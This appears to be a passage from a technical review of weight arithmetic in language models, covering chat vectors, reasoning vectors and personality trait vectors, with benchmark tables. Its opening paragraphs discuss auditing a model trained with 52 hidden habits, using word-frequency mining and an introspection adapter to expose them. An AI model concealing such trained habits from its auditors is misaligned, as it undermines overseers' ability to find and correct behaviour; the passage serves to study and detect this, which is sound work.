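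Diff Mining and the introspection adapter have both been tested on the model with 52 hidden habits. Diff Mining found words, including "chocolate", related to at least a third of the habits. With the adapter, the model explicitly admitted to 16 of them, or 31%. These answers are more informative, because an analyst can't tell from "chocolate" alone that the model adds it to recipes. Kocher and colleagues could match words to habits because they had the full list. But Diff Mining needs no training and no access to the inside of the model. Goel and colleagues compared their interpreters with methods that used only the models' written answers, so Diff Mining could also narrow the advantage they found.

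The choice of text affects what Diff Mining finds. One of the habits was to include a colour word in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared on the list only when the team used multilingual text. Diff Mining could similarly miss a behaviour with a rare trigger. Access to weights is more useful for such behaviours, because Weight Watch can flag the trigger the first time someone uses it, and the analyst can then remove the direction involved.

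Diff Mining can also identify some personas. For a model trained to love mathematics, words for mathematics in several languages were among the 100 words that gained most at about 80% of positions. A trait such as agreeableness has no such obvious subject, so Diff Mining would have to detect it from characteristic wording. This seems possible, since the top words for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps".

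## Chat vectors: adding a whole assistant's training to another model

A chat vector lets a developer reuse one model's chat training in another model. Such training is expensive, and most of the available examples are in English. Developers who want a chat model in another language often take an English-centred pretrained model and continue its pretraining on text in the new language. The result knows the language better but still can't follow instructions reliably. If the original pretrained model also has a chat version, they can subtract one from the other and add the difference to the new model:

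W_new = W_further-pretrained + (W_chat − W_pretrained)

*Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure. The chat model that supplies the vector is the donor, and the further pretrained model is the recipient.

### The separability assumption

Let τ be the chat vector and L the weight difference from further pretraining. The new model is W_pretrained + L + τ, so adding τ to the recipient gives the same weights as adding L to the donor. The results differ only if the added vector is scaled, since a coefficient below 1 weakens the chat training in the first case and the new language in the second.

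In *Enemray*, Ahmed (2026) used the second version for Hassaniya, an Arabic variety spoken mainly in Mauritania. Ahmed trained a rank-16 adapter for 12 of the 42 layers of a pretrained Gemma 4 model on Hassaniya text, then added it to the chat version with an untuned α of 0.7. After that, Ahmed trained the combined model further on conversations, so the final results don't show how well the addition worked by itself.

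Both versions assume that conversational behaviour and language knowledge are separate in weight space. This means the interaction between L and τ in the Taylor expansion has to be small. Weight disentanglement can't guarantee this, because a good reply to a Chinese question needs both the language and the chat training.

### Llama 2 in Chinese and Korean

Huang and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They compared the chat vector with ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese instructions with answers generated by GPT-4. They also tested a public model, Chinese-LLaMA, and its fine-tuned version.

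GPT-4 scored answers to 80 general questions on a scale of 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 judged the safety of replies to Chinese prompts in seven categories. The table gives the share of unsafe replies in one category, insults, and the share of Chinese-language replies to the safety prompts.

| Model | Answer quality | Unsafe replies (insults) | Replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional Chinese Llama 2** | | | |
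| Fine-tuned | 6.1 | 66.0% | 99.9% |
| Chat vector | 7.0 | 13.5% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuned + chat vector | 7.4 | 7.5% | 100% |
| Llama 2 Chat, further pretrained and fine-tuned | 6.5 | 13.0% | 99.9% |
| **Chinese-LLaMA** | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 7.6 | 5.0% | 100% |
| Chat vector | 7.1 | 2.5% | 20.9% |
| Fine-tuned + chat vector | 7.9 | 2.0% | 48.1% |
| Chat vector at half strength | 4.6 | 47.5% | 99.9% |
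| Fine-tuned + chat vector at half strength | 7.9 | 1.5% | 100% |

Adding the chat vector worked better than fine-tuning in one model family and worse in the other, but combining the two worked better than either alone in each family. The combination also worked better than starting from Llama 2 Chat and training it on Chinese, probably because the additional training removes some of the chat behaviour.

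The third row is the best evidence that refusals transfer. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model cut unsafe replies from 66% to 7.5%, and every reply was still in Chinese. Chinese-LLaMA with the chat vector also had a low unsafe rate, but it answered about four in five of the safety prompts in another language, mostly English, because the vector had transferred the donor model's tendency to reply in English along with its refusals.

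Halving the chat vector fixed the language problem but undid much of the chat training, unless the recipient had already been fine-tuned. Scaling this one vector therefore didn't cleanly separate the language of the replies from the quality of the behaviour. The problem also depended on the recipient, since a Korean version of Llama 2 answered all 80 general questions in Korean with the vector at full strength. It scored 6.1, compared with 4.2 for a fine-tuned Korean model.

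The vector also preserved English. In a 7-billion-weight version, fine-tuning on Chinese reduced the score on English questions to 1.6, while the model with the chat vector scored 7.0. Huang and colleagues report that the vector left knowledge of Chinese school and professional subjects intact, but all the models scored between 26% and 27% on that test. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the test could hardly have detected a loss.

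The paper gives one example of a conversation with several turns, in which a user asks the model to remember the words "lightning bolt" and later asks for them. The model with the chat vector recalled the words, while the version of Llama 2 Chat retrained on Chinese did not. The Chinese fine-tuning data contained no multi-turn conversations, so the ability probably came from the chat vector, but a single dialogue can't show how reliable that ability is.

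The method also worked with two other Llama 2 chat models as donors, and with Mistral 7B. The Mistral recipient had a different vocabulary, so Huang and colleagues left out the matrices that convert between tokens and activations, and halved the vector.

### How closely the result follows the donor

Chat vectors can also save developers from repeating chat training for each new version of a model. In *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) added Llama 3's chat vector to the pretrained Llama 3.1. The 70-billion-weight version reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 chat model's performance, averaged over their benchmarks.

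The 8-billion-weight version of the new model scored within about 6 points of the donor, the Llama 3 chat model, on all twelve benchmarks. On competition mathematics, it solved 28.9% of problems, compared with 27.6% for the donor and 49.7% for the official Llama 3.1 chat model. On a test of using software tools, it scored 51.9%, compared with 48.9% for the donor and 82.1% for the official model.

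Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, also tried the reverse, adding the newer chat vector to the older pretrained Llama 3.0. The resulting model solved 44.7% of the competition problems, compared with 28.8% for Llama 3.0's own chat version. So a chat vector seems to carry the skills and gaps of the particular chat model it came from, rather than a general ability to be an assistant.

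These transfers all rely on a shared ancestor, but models that share one can still be too different for a transfer to work well. Lin and colleagues tested this with five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. The first three came from general web pretraining (stage 1) and the last two from a shorter stage with more scientific and mathematical text (stage 2). They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics data and added the resulting weight differences to the other checkpoints. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

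| Source of the weight difference | Added to the end of stage 1 | Added to the end of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 65.5% |
| Early stage 1 | 32.0% | 19.6% |
| Middle of stage 1 | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| End of stage 1 | 60.4% (own) | 70.3% |
| Middle of stage 2 | 22.6% | 77.1% |
| End of stage 2 | 24.0% | 75.5% (own) |

A weight difference from a nearby source could work as well as the recipient's own fine-tuning, while one from a distant source could destroy most of the recipient's ability. Distance doesn't fully explain the results, because the weight difference from the end of stage 1 helped the final checkpoint, but the one from the final checkpoint didn't help the end of stage 1, even though the distance is the same either way. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger recipients benefit more from a transferred difference.

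### Reasoning vectors

A reasoning vector is the change in a model's weights from training it to work through problems at length. Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (*Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, 2025) subtracted the weights of Qwen-32B from those of s1-32B, a version trained on 1,000 worked solutions. They added the difference to EZO, a Japanese chat model of the same shape, and tested the resulting model on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition.

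| Model | Correct in Japanese | Correct in English |
|---|---|---|
| EZO, α = 0 | 4 | 7 |
| α = 0.25 | 6 | 8 |
| α = 0.5 | 7 | 13 |
| α = 0.75 | 10 | 15 |
| α = 1 | 10 | 16 |
| s1-32B (donor) | 9 | 14 |

The scores rise steadily with α, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Each score comes from one run, and an answer counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. This rule probably favours reasoning models, because they write much longer answers with many intermediate numbers. EZO could already follow instructions, so the experiment tests whether a chat model can gain a skill, not whether a pretrained model can become an assistant.

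Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate reasoning by subtracting the weights of one version of a Qwen2.5 model from those of another. Both versions had trained on the same mathematics problems, the first with supervised fine-tuning and the second with reinforcement learning. Adding the difference to the official chat model with 1.5 billion weights raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 45.1% to 47.7%.

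Zbeeb and colleagues got their headline accuracy of 50.0% by adding the vector and also prompting the model to "Think step by step". The unmodified chat model didn't receive that instruction in the comparison, so some of the gain may come from the prompt. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy to 33.4%, a much larger change than the gain from adding it. They take this as evidence that the vector contains reasoning ability. The drop could also come from general damage to the model, which a test with a random vector of the same size would help rule out.

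Developers already use these methods in released models. rinna's *QwQ Bakeneko 32B*, a Japanese reasoning model, combines a chat vector with preference training. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) merged a Thai model with a DeepSeek R1-type reasoning model for about $120 of computing. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) added chat vectors from ordinary models to diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of generating it in the usual order. This improved scores on all nine benchmarks when the diffusion models already had chat training.

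### Cantonese: a gain at 8B and a loss at 30B

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, applied the original procedure to two pretrained Qwen3 models. They continued pretraining both on 784 million tokens of text, much of it about Hong Kong, then added a chat vector at full strength. The smaller model has 8 billion weights. The larger has 30 billion and is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many sub-networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, so each token uses only about 3 billion weights.

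The small model's average score on a Hong Kong benchmark was 2.15 points (3.18%) higher than its donor's, while the large model's was 1.94 points (2.55%) lower than its donor's.

| Questions | 8B donor | 8B with chat vector | 30B donor | 30B with chat vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English (MMLU) | 81.1 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 80.7 |
| General knowledge, Cantonese | 76.7 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 80.3 |
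| Hong Kong culture | 57.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 | 70.2 |
| Cantonese language | 39.5 | 41.5 | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| Academic and professional | 81.6 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 85.6 |
| Average | 67.4 | 69.5 | 76.3 | 74.4 |

Most of the small model's gain came from questions about Hong Kong culture. It learned about that culture during the further pretraining and kept the knowledge when the chat vector was added. The large model started with more knowledge of Hong Kong and learned less from the same text, so it had less to gain.

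It lost points mostly in English. About 4% of its answers to the English questions had trouble ending. Even if all of these would otherwise have been correct, they would explain only about 4 of the 6 points lost on that test. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from failing to stop reasoning rather than from missing knowledge.

Neither the small nor the large model reasoned consistently in Cantonese, a failure that multiple-choice scores did not show. When Cheng and colleagues asked a mathematics question in Cantonese, the small model answered correctly but reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as its donor did. The large model began in Cantonese and drifted into formal written Chinese. Neither donor could translate well between written Chinese and Cantonese, and the chat vector could not supply that ability. The final models reasoned consistently in Cantonese only after reinforcement learning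 that heavily penalised other languages.

### Possible causes of the loss

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the router may be responsible. The chat vector changes the router as well as the experts, so the router may send English text to experts that the further pretraining had adapted to Chinese or Cantonese. This is plausible because a small change in the router's scores can make it choose a different expert, changing the output abruptly rather than in proportion to α.

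*Router Prior Bias* (2026) gives some indirect support. It found that mixture-of-experts models, including the pretrained Qwen3 30B, did better after further training if they loosely kept their original routing, but it didn't test weight arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues have proposed a direct test but haven't run it. They would record which experts handle English and Cantonese text before and after each step.

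The donors also differed. The small model's chat vector came from the original Qwen3 8B, which can answer with or without reasoning. The large model's came from a later release, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, which always reasons. A vector from more extensive training could be larger and interact more with the new language, and a donor that reasons at length could make unfinished answers more likely. Repeating the experiment with the original 30B chat model would separate the donor's effect from the architecture's.

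Distance from the shared ancestor has the least support. The only related measurement is the change in the norm of the weights during further pretraining, which was 0.044% for the large model and 0.085% for the small one. This doesn't measure distance, because weights can move far without changing their norm. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same norm but are 1.41 apart. Still, the large model also trained at half the small one's learning rate, and nothing suggests that it moved further.

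Cheng and colleagues tested none of these explanations. Their two merged models differed in architecture and donor as well as size. Size alone is an unlikely cause, since Cao and colleagues had good results with a 70-billion-weight model that doesn't use experts.

### Does the donor's character transfer?

A chat vector contains everything that chat training changed, including the format of answers, refusals, knowledge, writing style and persona. The experiments show that several of these can transfer, and that unwanted habits such as replying in English come with them. The experiments don't show whether the new model has the donor's character. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers on qualities such as usefulness, correctness and detail, so a warm assistant and a cold one could receive the same score.

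No published study appears to have measured a model's persona before and after adding a chat vector. The closest evidence comes from activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for traits from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and found that these directions still steered the same traits in the finished chat model. A recipient may therefore already represent many traits, and the chat vector may mainly change how strongly the model expresses them. In that case, the new model's character would depend on the recipient's pretraining as well as on the donor.

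A persona can also vary between languages within one model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) applied the method of *The Assistant Axis* in 31 languages, finding for each the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's default assistant from the characters it can play. The cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, while two separate English measurements had a similarity of 0.97. Languages with less text on the web generally differed more from English, except Chinese, at 0.62.

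These differences had only a small effect on behaviour. Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from its assistant persona while asking it to play a harmful character. Using a language's own direction instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful help by 2.1 percentage points. Still, an English personality test might fail to detect a change that matters to people who use the model in another language.

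In a proper test, judges would rate ordinary replies in both languages from the donor, the recipient with the chat vector, and the same recipient after conventional fine-tuning instead. The ratings would need to be adjusted for length, since a reasoning donor can make every answer longer. A chat vector would still mix many traits. Trait vectors allow a narrower test, and Sun and colleagues have already moved them to related Korean and vision models.

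## Personality vectors from one-sided fine-tuning

One-sided fine-tuning trains a model towards one end of a trait, such as high extraversion. Sun and colleagues built ten trait vectors this way. Adding one strengthened its trait smoothly, and most of the vectors also worked in related models. Subtracting one did not reliably produce the opposite trait, probably because all ten vectors also make a model talk like a person.

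### Ten vectors from one dataset

The training data come from *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which has 10,000 everyday social situations. Each situation has ten short replies, one for the high end and one for the low end of every Big Five trait. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned five small Llama models, one per trait, on about 846,000 Facebook posts labelled with their writers' personality scores. A larger Llama model then wrote the replies. As it chose each token, Li and colleagues took the scores that the trait's small model gave to the possible next tokens and added half of each to the larger model's score.

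In one example, Sharif asks a friend how they feel after a stressful moment. The high-agreeableness reply calls Sharif an amazing friend, and the low-agreeableness reply accuses him of trying to get on the speaker's good side. But the high-conscientiousness and low-neuroticism replies both begin "Thanks, Sharif. I appreciate your help. I'm feeling much better now." All ten replies are brief and casual, and sound like a person with feelings. A model trained on any of the ten sets will learn this style along with the trait.

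Sun and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. GPT-4o's interview scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, moved in the intended direction for all ten Llama models.

### Scaling one trait

For each Llama vector, Sun and colleagues made 20 models with scaling coefficients (α) from 0.1 to 2. The coefficient's correlation with the target trait's score was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that amplifies or suppresses individual neurons. With the low-agreeableness vector at α = 1, the model introduced itself as interested only in people who could help it achieve its goal. At α = 2, it called the reader a pawn to use and then discard like trash.

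The effect is not proportional to α, despite the high correlation. Agreeableness was 4.24 in the base model, and 4.69 and 1.33 in the two fine-tuned models, which correspond to α = 1. Scores overall ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, so doubling α moved the score at most about 0.2 points further in either direction. The scale's limits of 1 and 5 explain some of this flattening, but Xu and colleagues saw a similar curve with a measure that has no such limits.

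The plots of these results can also mislead, because they put two different vectors on one axis from −2 to 2. The models to the right of zero were made by adding the high-trait vector, and those to the left by adding the low-trait vector, not by subtracting the high-trait one. The smooth curve through zero is therefore not evidence about the effect of subtraction.

Single vectors had no noticeable effect on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, at any α up to 2, which is good for practical use. Steering activations can also give smooth control. *PERSONA* (2026) uses this method and also reports correlations above 0.9 for most traits on a version of the same questionnaire.

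Fine-tuning a model on a trait may have much the same effect as prompting it to show that trait. When Sun and colleagues gave the base model a prompt describing a trait, its activations on the questionnaire had a cosine similarity above 0.90 with those of the trait-trained model in every layer. They conclude that the vectors mostly bring out traits that the base model can already represent.

### Combining five traits

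Sun and colleagues built whole personalities by combining one vector for each of the five traits. Choosing the high or low vector for each trait gives 32 combinations, and they built each one at four strengths, from α = 0.1 to 0.4. They stopped at 0.4 because instruction following deteriorated once the five coefficients added up to more than 2. For each trait, they calculated the correlation between the intended level and the measured one.

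They also tried two methods for reducing interference between vectors. The first, DaRE ("drop and rescale"), comes from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*. It sets each entry of a weight difference to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. An entry w then has an average value of

p · 0 + (1 − p) · w/(1 − p) = w

so the average output of each matrix stays the same. Take the toy difference [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]] with p = 0.5. Each 0.5 becomes either 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1), the first output number is then 0, 1 or 2 instead of always 1, but its average is still 1. In a matrix with thousands of columns, most of these errors cancel. Yu and colleagues could remove 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance. This worked for fine-tuning that had changed each weight by no more than about 0.002. It failed after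 further pretraining, where the changes reached about 0.03.

The second method is *TIES-Merging* (2023), which *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes in three steps:

1. Set the smallest entries of each task vector to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries from all the vectors and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the entries with that sign, and ignore the others.

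For example, if three vectors would change a weight by 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, the total is positive, so the merged change is the average of the two positive values, 0.3.

The table shows the correlations averaged over the five traits. The word counts come from the models' self-introductions.

| Method | Interview, Llama | Interview, Qwen | Word counts, Llama | Word counts, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
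| Prompt with trait adjectives | 0.834 | 0.883 | 0.289 | 0.364 |
| Changing individual neurons | 0.429 | 0.327 | 0.209 | 0.231 |
| Plain addition | 0.575 | 0.548 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| Addition with DaRE | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.304 | 0.242 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.313 | 0.209 | 0.103 |
| TIES with DaRE | 0.623 | 0.608 | 0.282 | 0.248 |

In the interviews, a simple prompt controlled the five traits much better than any kind of weight arithmetic. This advantage may be somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues warn that prompts full of trait words can overlap with the wording of the questionnaire, so the model partly repeats words from its prompt. On word counts, addition with DaRE did slightly better than prompting in Llama, with a correlation of 0.304 against 0.289. But both correlations are weak, and prompting was clearly ahead in Qwen, so the Llama result is not good evidence that weight arithmetic changes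 a model's style more deeply than prompting does.

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop in correlation, from above 0.9 with one vector to 0.575 with five, to interference. They found cosine similarities above 0.3 among all ten vectors, far above chance. Interference is a likely cause, but the two correlations are not directly comparable because the single-trait models used coefficients up to 2 and the combined models only up to 0.4. Smaller changes are harder to distinguish from noise, which lowers the correlation even without interference.

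It is also unclear why DaRE helps. Sun and colleagues suggest that it removes overlap between the vectors. With p = 0.5, it roughly halves their cosine similarity, but only by adding random noise to each vector. The part the vectors share is on average as large as before, and five copies of it still add up in the merged model. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because Sun and colleagues tried five drop rates and compared them on the same kind of correlation they report, while plain addition had no such setting to adjust. Still, DaRE also raised the interview correlation in Qwen, so the gain is probably not just luck.

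TIES without DaRE made no difference to Llama's interview results and made Qwen's much worse. This may be because TIES chooses one sign for each weight and discards entries with the opposite sign. If all the vectors contain the same conversational habits, those habits will often determine the sign, and TIES will discard entries that distinguish one trait from the others.

### Subtraction does not mirror addition

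If a trait vector contained only its trait, subtracting the low-extraversion vector would make a model more extraverted. Sun and colleagues tested this by subtracting each of the ten Llama vectors (α = −1). The table gives the interview score for the target trait for each.

| Trait | Base model | High vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector added | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
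| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.28 | 2.06 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.76 | 2.02 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 2.60 | 1.33 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 1.30 | 2.20 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the score every time, as hoped. Subtracting a low-trait vector should have raised it, but all five scores in the last column are below the base model's. The difference for extraversion is only 0.05, which is negligible. The paper's text nevertheless states that subtracting a low-trait vector increased the score, and cites this as confirmation that the vectors have a direction along the trait.

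They do seem to have such a direction, but most of the effect of subtracting a vector did not depend on which end of the trait it came from. For every trait, subtracting the low vector left a higher score than subtracting the high one. Averaged over the five traits and both vectors, subtraction lowered the score by about 1.0 point, and the choice of vector changed that by only about 0.45 points in either direction.

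The cosine similarities support the same explanation. The high and low vectors for each trait have a similarity above 0.3, whereas exact opposites would have a similarity of −1. As before, let each vector be the sum of a shared part C and a part of its own, T₊ or T₋. For simplicity, suppose that the two vectors are equally long and that C is perpendicular to T₊ and T₋. If T₊ and T₋ are unrelated, a similarity of 0.3 means that C accounts for 30% of each vector's squared length. If T₊ and T₋ are exact opposites, they lower the similarity, so C must account for 65% to bring it to 0.3. These shares are minimums because all the measured similarities are above 0.3.

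Sun and colleagues report that subtracting C makes the model give disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", even though the interview instructions were to imagine being a real person. All ten training sets teach the model to speak as a person, so subtracting any of the vectors pushes it away from doing so. Sun and colleagues suggest that subtraction removes some general conversational ability along with the trait.

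The disclaimers probably also distort the scores. GPT-4o's instructions defined 1 as not having the trait at all and 3 as neutral. An answer that denies having feelings shows no warmth, curiosity or anxiety, so it could easily get a low score on every trait. This would explain why subtracting the high-extraversion vector gave a lower extraversion score (1.35) than training on introverted dialogues did (1.95). A low score could mean either that the model is introverted or that it declined to describe itself. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the disclaimers appeared.

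The shared part may not be the only cause. Adding the low-neuroticism vector and subtracting it both lowered neuroticism, so nonlinearity in the network or in the scoring must also contribute.

### Moving the vectors to related models

Sun and colleagues also added the trait vectors to models that other training had already changed. For these tests they mostly used

W_new = W_base + 0.6·ΔW_other + 1.4·ΔW_trait

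where ΔW_other is the weight difference from the other training. Both differences went through DaRE first. The formula exaggerates the trait and weakens the other training to 60% of its strength.

The vectors were first added to role-play models trained to speak as characters such as Beethoven. The high-extraversion vector raised the Beethoven model's extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. When asked about being shy, the original model described a shy and isolated childhood, while the changed model denied any shyness and called itself a genius. The change also weakened the character to 60%, which would probably have raised the score a little by itself, but only towards the base model's 2.8, so most of the increase must come from the trait vector.

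The characters remained recognisable. With the low-conscientiousness vector, Voldemort declared that plans are for the weak instead of boasting of careful planning. This is encouraging for adjusting one trait of an existing persona, but the paper's only evidence that the rest of the character survived is sample answers.

The next recipients were a Korean and a Chinese version of Llama 3.1. The trait vectors came entirely from English dialogues.

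| Trait | Korean: low added | Korean: original | Korean: high added | Chinese: low added | Chinese: original | Chinese: high added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.10 | 4.46 | 4.60 | 3.20 | 3.32 | 4.90 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.38 | 4.00 | 3.38 | 2.11 | 3.20 | 4.67 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.15 | 4.44 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Agreeableness | 2.56 | 3.89 | 4.33 | 2.22 | 3.11 | 4.22 |
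| Neuroticism | 2.25 | 2.58 | 3.13 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 4.00 |

Eighteen of the 20 scores moved in the intended direction, though several of the changes were tiny. The exceptions were the high-conscientiousness vector in the Korean model, which lowered the score from 4.00 to 3.38, and the low-neuroticism vector in the Chinese model, which raised it from 1.43 to 2.00. Weakening the Chinese training could explain the rise in neuroticism, because it moves the model back towards Llama's score of 2.57. Weakening the Korean training can't fully explain the drop in conscientiousness, because 3.38 is below the scores of both the Korean model and Llama. Testing each recipient at 60% strength without a trait vector would have shown how much the weakening alone changed the scores.

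Sun and colleagues take the result as a sign that the vectors encode traits and not just English phrases. That seems right, but Llama 3.1 already handles many languages, so an extraverted Llama might well be extraverted in Korean without any transfer. They don't report how the trait-trained Llama models behave in Korean or Chinese. Comparing against those models would show how much of the vector's effect is lost in transfer.

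The last recipient was a model that can also process images. Sun and colleagues showed photographs to its high-trait and low-trait versions and asked how each scene made them feel. The photographs had been liked on Flickr by people with known personality scores. Ten people judged which version's answer was more favourable. The versions tended to respond more favourably to pictures that people with the matching trait had liked.

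This is an effect of personality training, but it may hardly be a transfer. In *llama-3.1-8B-vision-378*, yeswondwerr and qtnx_ describe a module that connects an image encoder to Llama 3. They then applied the module to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If they left the language model's weights unchanged, the recipient's language weights are identical to the base model's, so ΔW_other is zero and the experiment adds the trait vector to the model it came from.

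All these recipients descend from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Sun and colleagues used to measure the vectors. The experiments therefore show that a trait vector can still work after some further training of its own base model. They don't test whether it would work in a model with different pretraining.

### Missing controls

The study has no control model trained without a target trait, though one would have been easy to make. Li and colleagues took their situations from SODA, a collection of dialogues that already contains an ordinary reply to each. Training a copy of Llama on those replies would show how much the scores change just because the model has learned to chat like a person. To test whether the shared part causes the failed reversals, one could subtract the control's weight difference from the low-extraversion vector, then subtract what remains from the base model. A random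 vector of the same size would be a useful second control.

The more serious gap in the evidence that each vector isolates one trait is the lack of scores for other traits. Ten vectors and five traits give 50 possible scores, but the paper reports only ten, one for each vector on its own trait. The high-extraversion vector may also make a model more agreeable or less neurotic, and these results would not show it.

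There is good reason to expect such effects. When Li and colleagues trained models on the same data, most traits rose and fell together, with neuroticism as the main exception. They count this as a success because human traits are correlated in a similar way, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to change one trait alone.

The effects on ability are also uncertain. Sun and colleagues found little change in activations on school mathematics problems, but they don't report accuracy on those problems. Li and colleagues did measure accuracy after training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of the ten sets. The original model solved 64.7% of GSM8K problems, and the trained models solved between 0.5% and 53.3%. The test instructions also contributed to the drop. They told the trained models what personality to have, and a similar instruction lowered the original model's accuracy in nine of ten cases.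 Li and colleagues' 70-billion-weight model mostly kept its accuracy or improved. Still, the smaller model's results show that a small change in activations is not enough to conclude that a trait vector leaves mathematical ability unchanged.

Sun and colleagues could check part of this without training any new models. They already have models fine-tuned toward both ends of each trait, so for each pair they could subtract one model's weights from the other's and score the effect of that difference on all five traits.

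## Adapters trained on both poles of a trait

Subtracting an adapter reverses its effect much more reliably when the training data contrast the two ends of a trait. Sun and colleagues' low-trait vectors, each trained on only one end of a trait, never raised the trait's score when subtracted. Training on contrasting data largely fixes this, but the resulting adapters also change other traits, and the training procedure changes the model even when no trait is targeted.

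### Training on contrasting answers

The main study of this design is *Persona Cartography*, by Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues. They trained one adapter to amplify each Big Five trait and one to suppress it, plus a control adapter with no target trait. They used six chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. Most of the results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the other five models mainly with a trait questionnaire and a general knowledge test.

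The procedure is a modified version of an existing method called Open Character Training. It has two stages:

1. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, writes two answers to each prompt. One fits a description of the wanted character, and the other shows the opposite end of the trait. Preference training then favours the first.
2. The model writes reflections on its new character and conversations with itself, then trains on them.

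In the description for high extraversion, for example, the model is like a person high in extraversion, unlike one low in it, and doesn't vary on the other four traits. In the original method, the rejected answer came from the model being trained. Baines and colleagues had the teacher write it instead, and found that this weakened the correlations between traits and helped amplifiers and suppressors push in opposite directions. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher gave essentially the same results.

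### Why the rejected answer matters

The first stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which increases the margin

m = log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)]

Here y₁ is the wanted answer and y₂ is the rejected one. The probability of an answer y is π(y) under the model in training and π₀(y) under the starting model. Let g(y) be the gradient of log π(y), the direction in weight space that raises the probability of y fastest. The first training step is proportional to g(y₁) − g(y₂).

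Suppose the teacher writes an outgoing and a reserved answer to the same prompt. Their gradients are c + t₊ and c + t₋, where c is the part they share because of the teacher's style, the format and the topic. Let g₀ be the gradient for the model's own answer. The first step then depends on the data as follows:

| Training data | Step towards the high end | Step towards the low end |
|---|---|---|
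| Wanted answers only | c + t₊ | c + t₋ |
| Wanted answer against the model's own | c + t₊ − g₀ | c + t₋ − g₀ |
| Wanted answer against the opposite answer | t₊ − t₋ | t₋ − t₊ |

The two steps are exact opposites only in the last row. The cancellation is the same as in a paired difference, but it happens during training, one prompt at a time. In the middle row, both steps still contain c − g₀, the difference between the teacher's writing and the model's.

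The cancellation is exact only for the first step, and only if both adapters train on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The second stage has no rejected answers, so nothing cancels there.

A researcher's working notes, *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, show the same effect in the training text. The researcher turned the answers for 100 traits into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. The wanted answers for opposite traits had an average cosine similarity of +0.79, because all the answers sounded like a helpful assistant. Subtracting the embeddings of the rejected answers lowered the average to −0.25, close to the −0.21 between the trained adapters for opposite traits.

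The similarity between opposite traits also differs between the two stages. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026) describes a later set of 134 adapters in which it was −0.08 after preference training and +0.12 for the weight differences from the reflection stage.

In Llama, Baines and colleagues found a negative cosine similarity between the amplifier and the suppressor for all five traits. Versions of their pipeline without teacher-written opposites did not put the two on opposite sides of the base model. This comparison within one study is better evidence for the role of contrast than a comparison with Sun and colleagues, whose work also differed in using full fine-tuning, casual dialogues and interview scores.

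Adapters trained on opposite poles of a trait are far from exact opposites in their weights. For *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)* (2026), the same researcher trained ten new adapters for Qwen3.5-4B from the trait descriptions in *Persona Cartography*. The lines through opposite adapters were 65 to 83 degrees apart (an absolute cosine similarity of 0.13 to 0.43), whereas exact opposites would lie on one line. Subtracting an amplifier therefore changes the weights differently from adding a suppressor, even if both lower the trait, and the side effects may differ.

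### Single adapters

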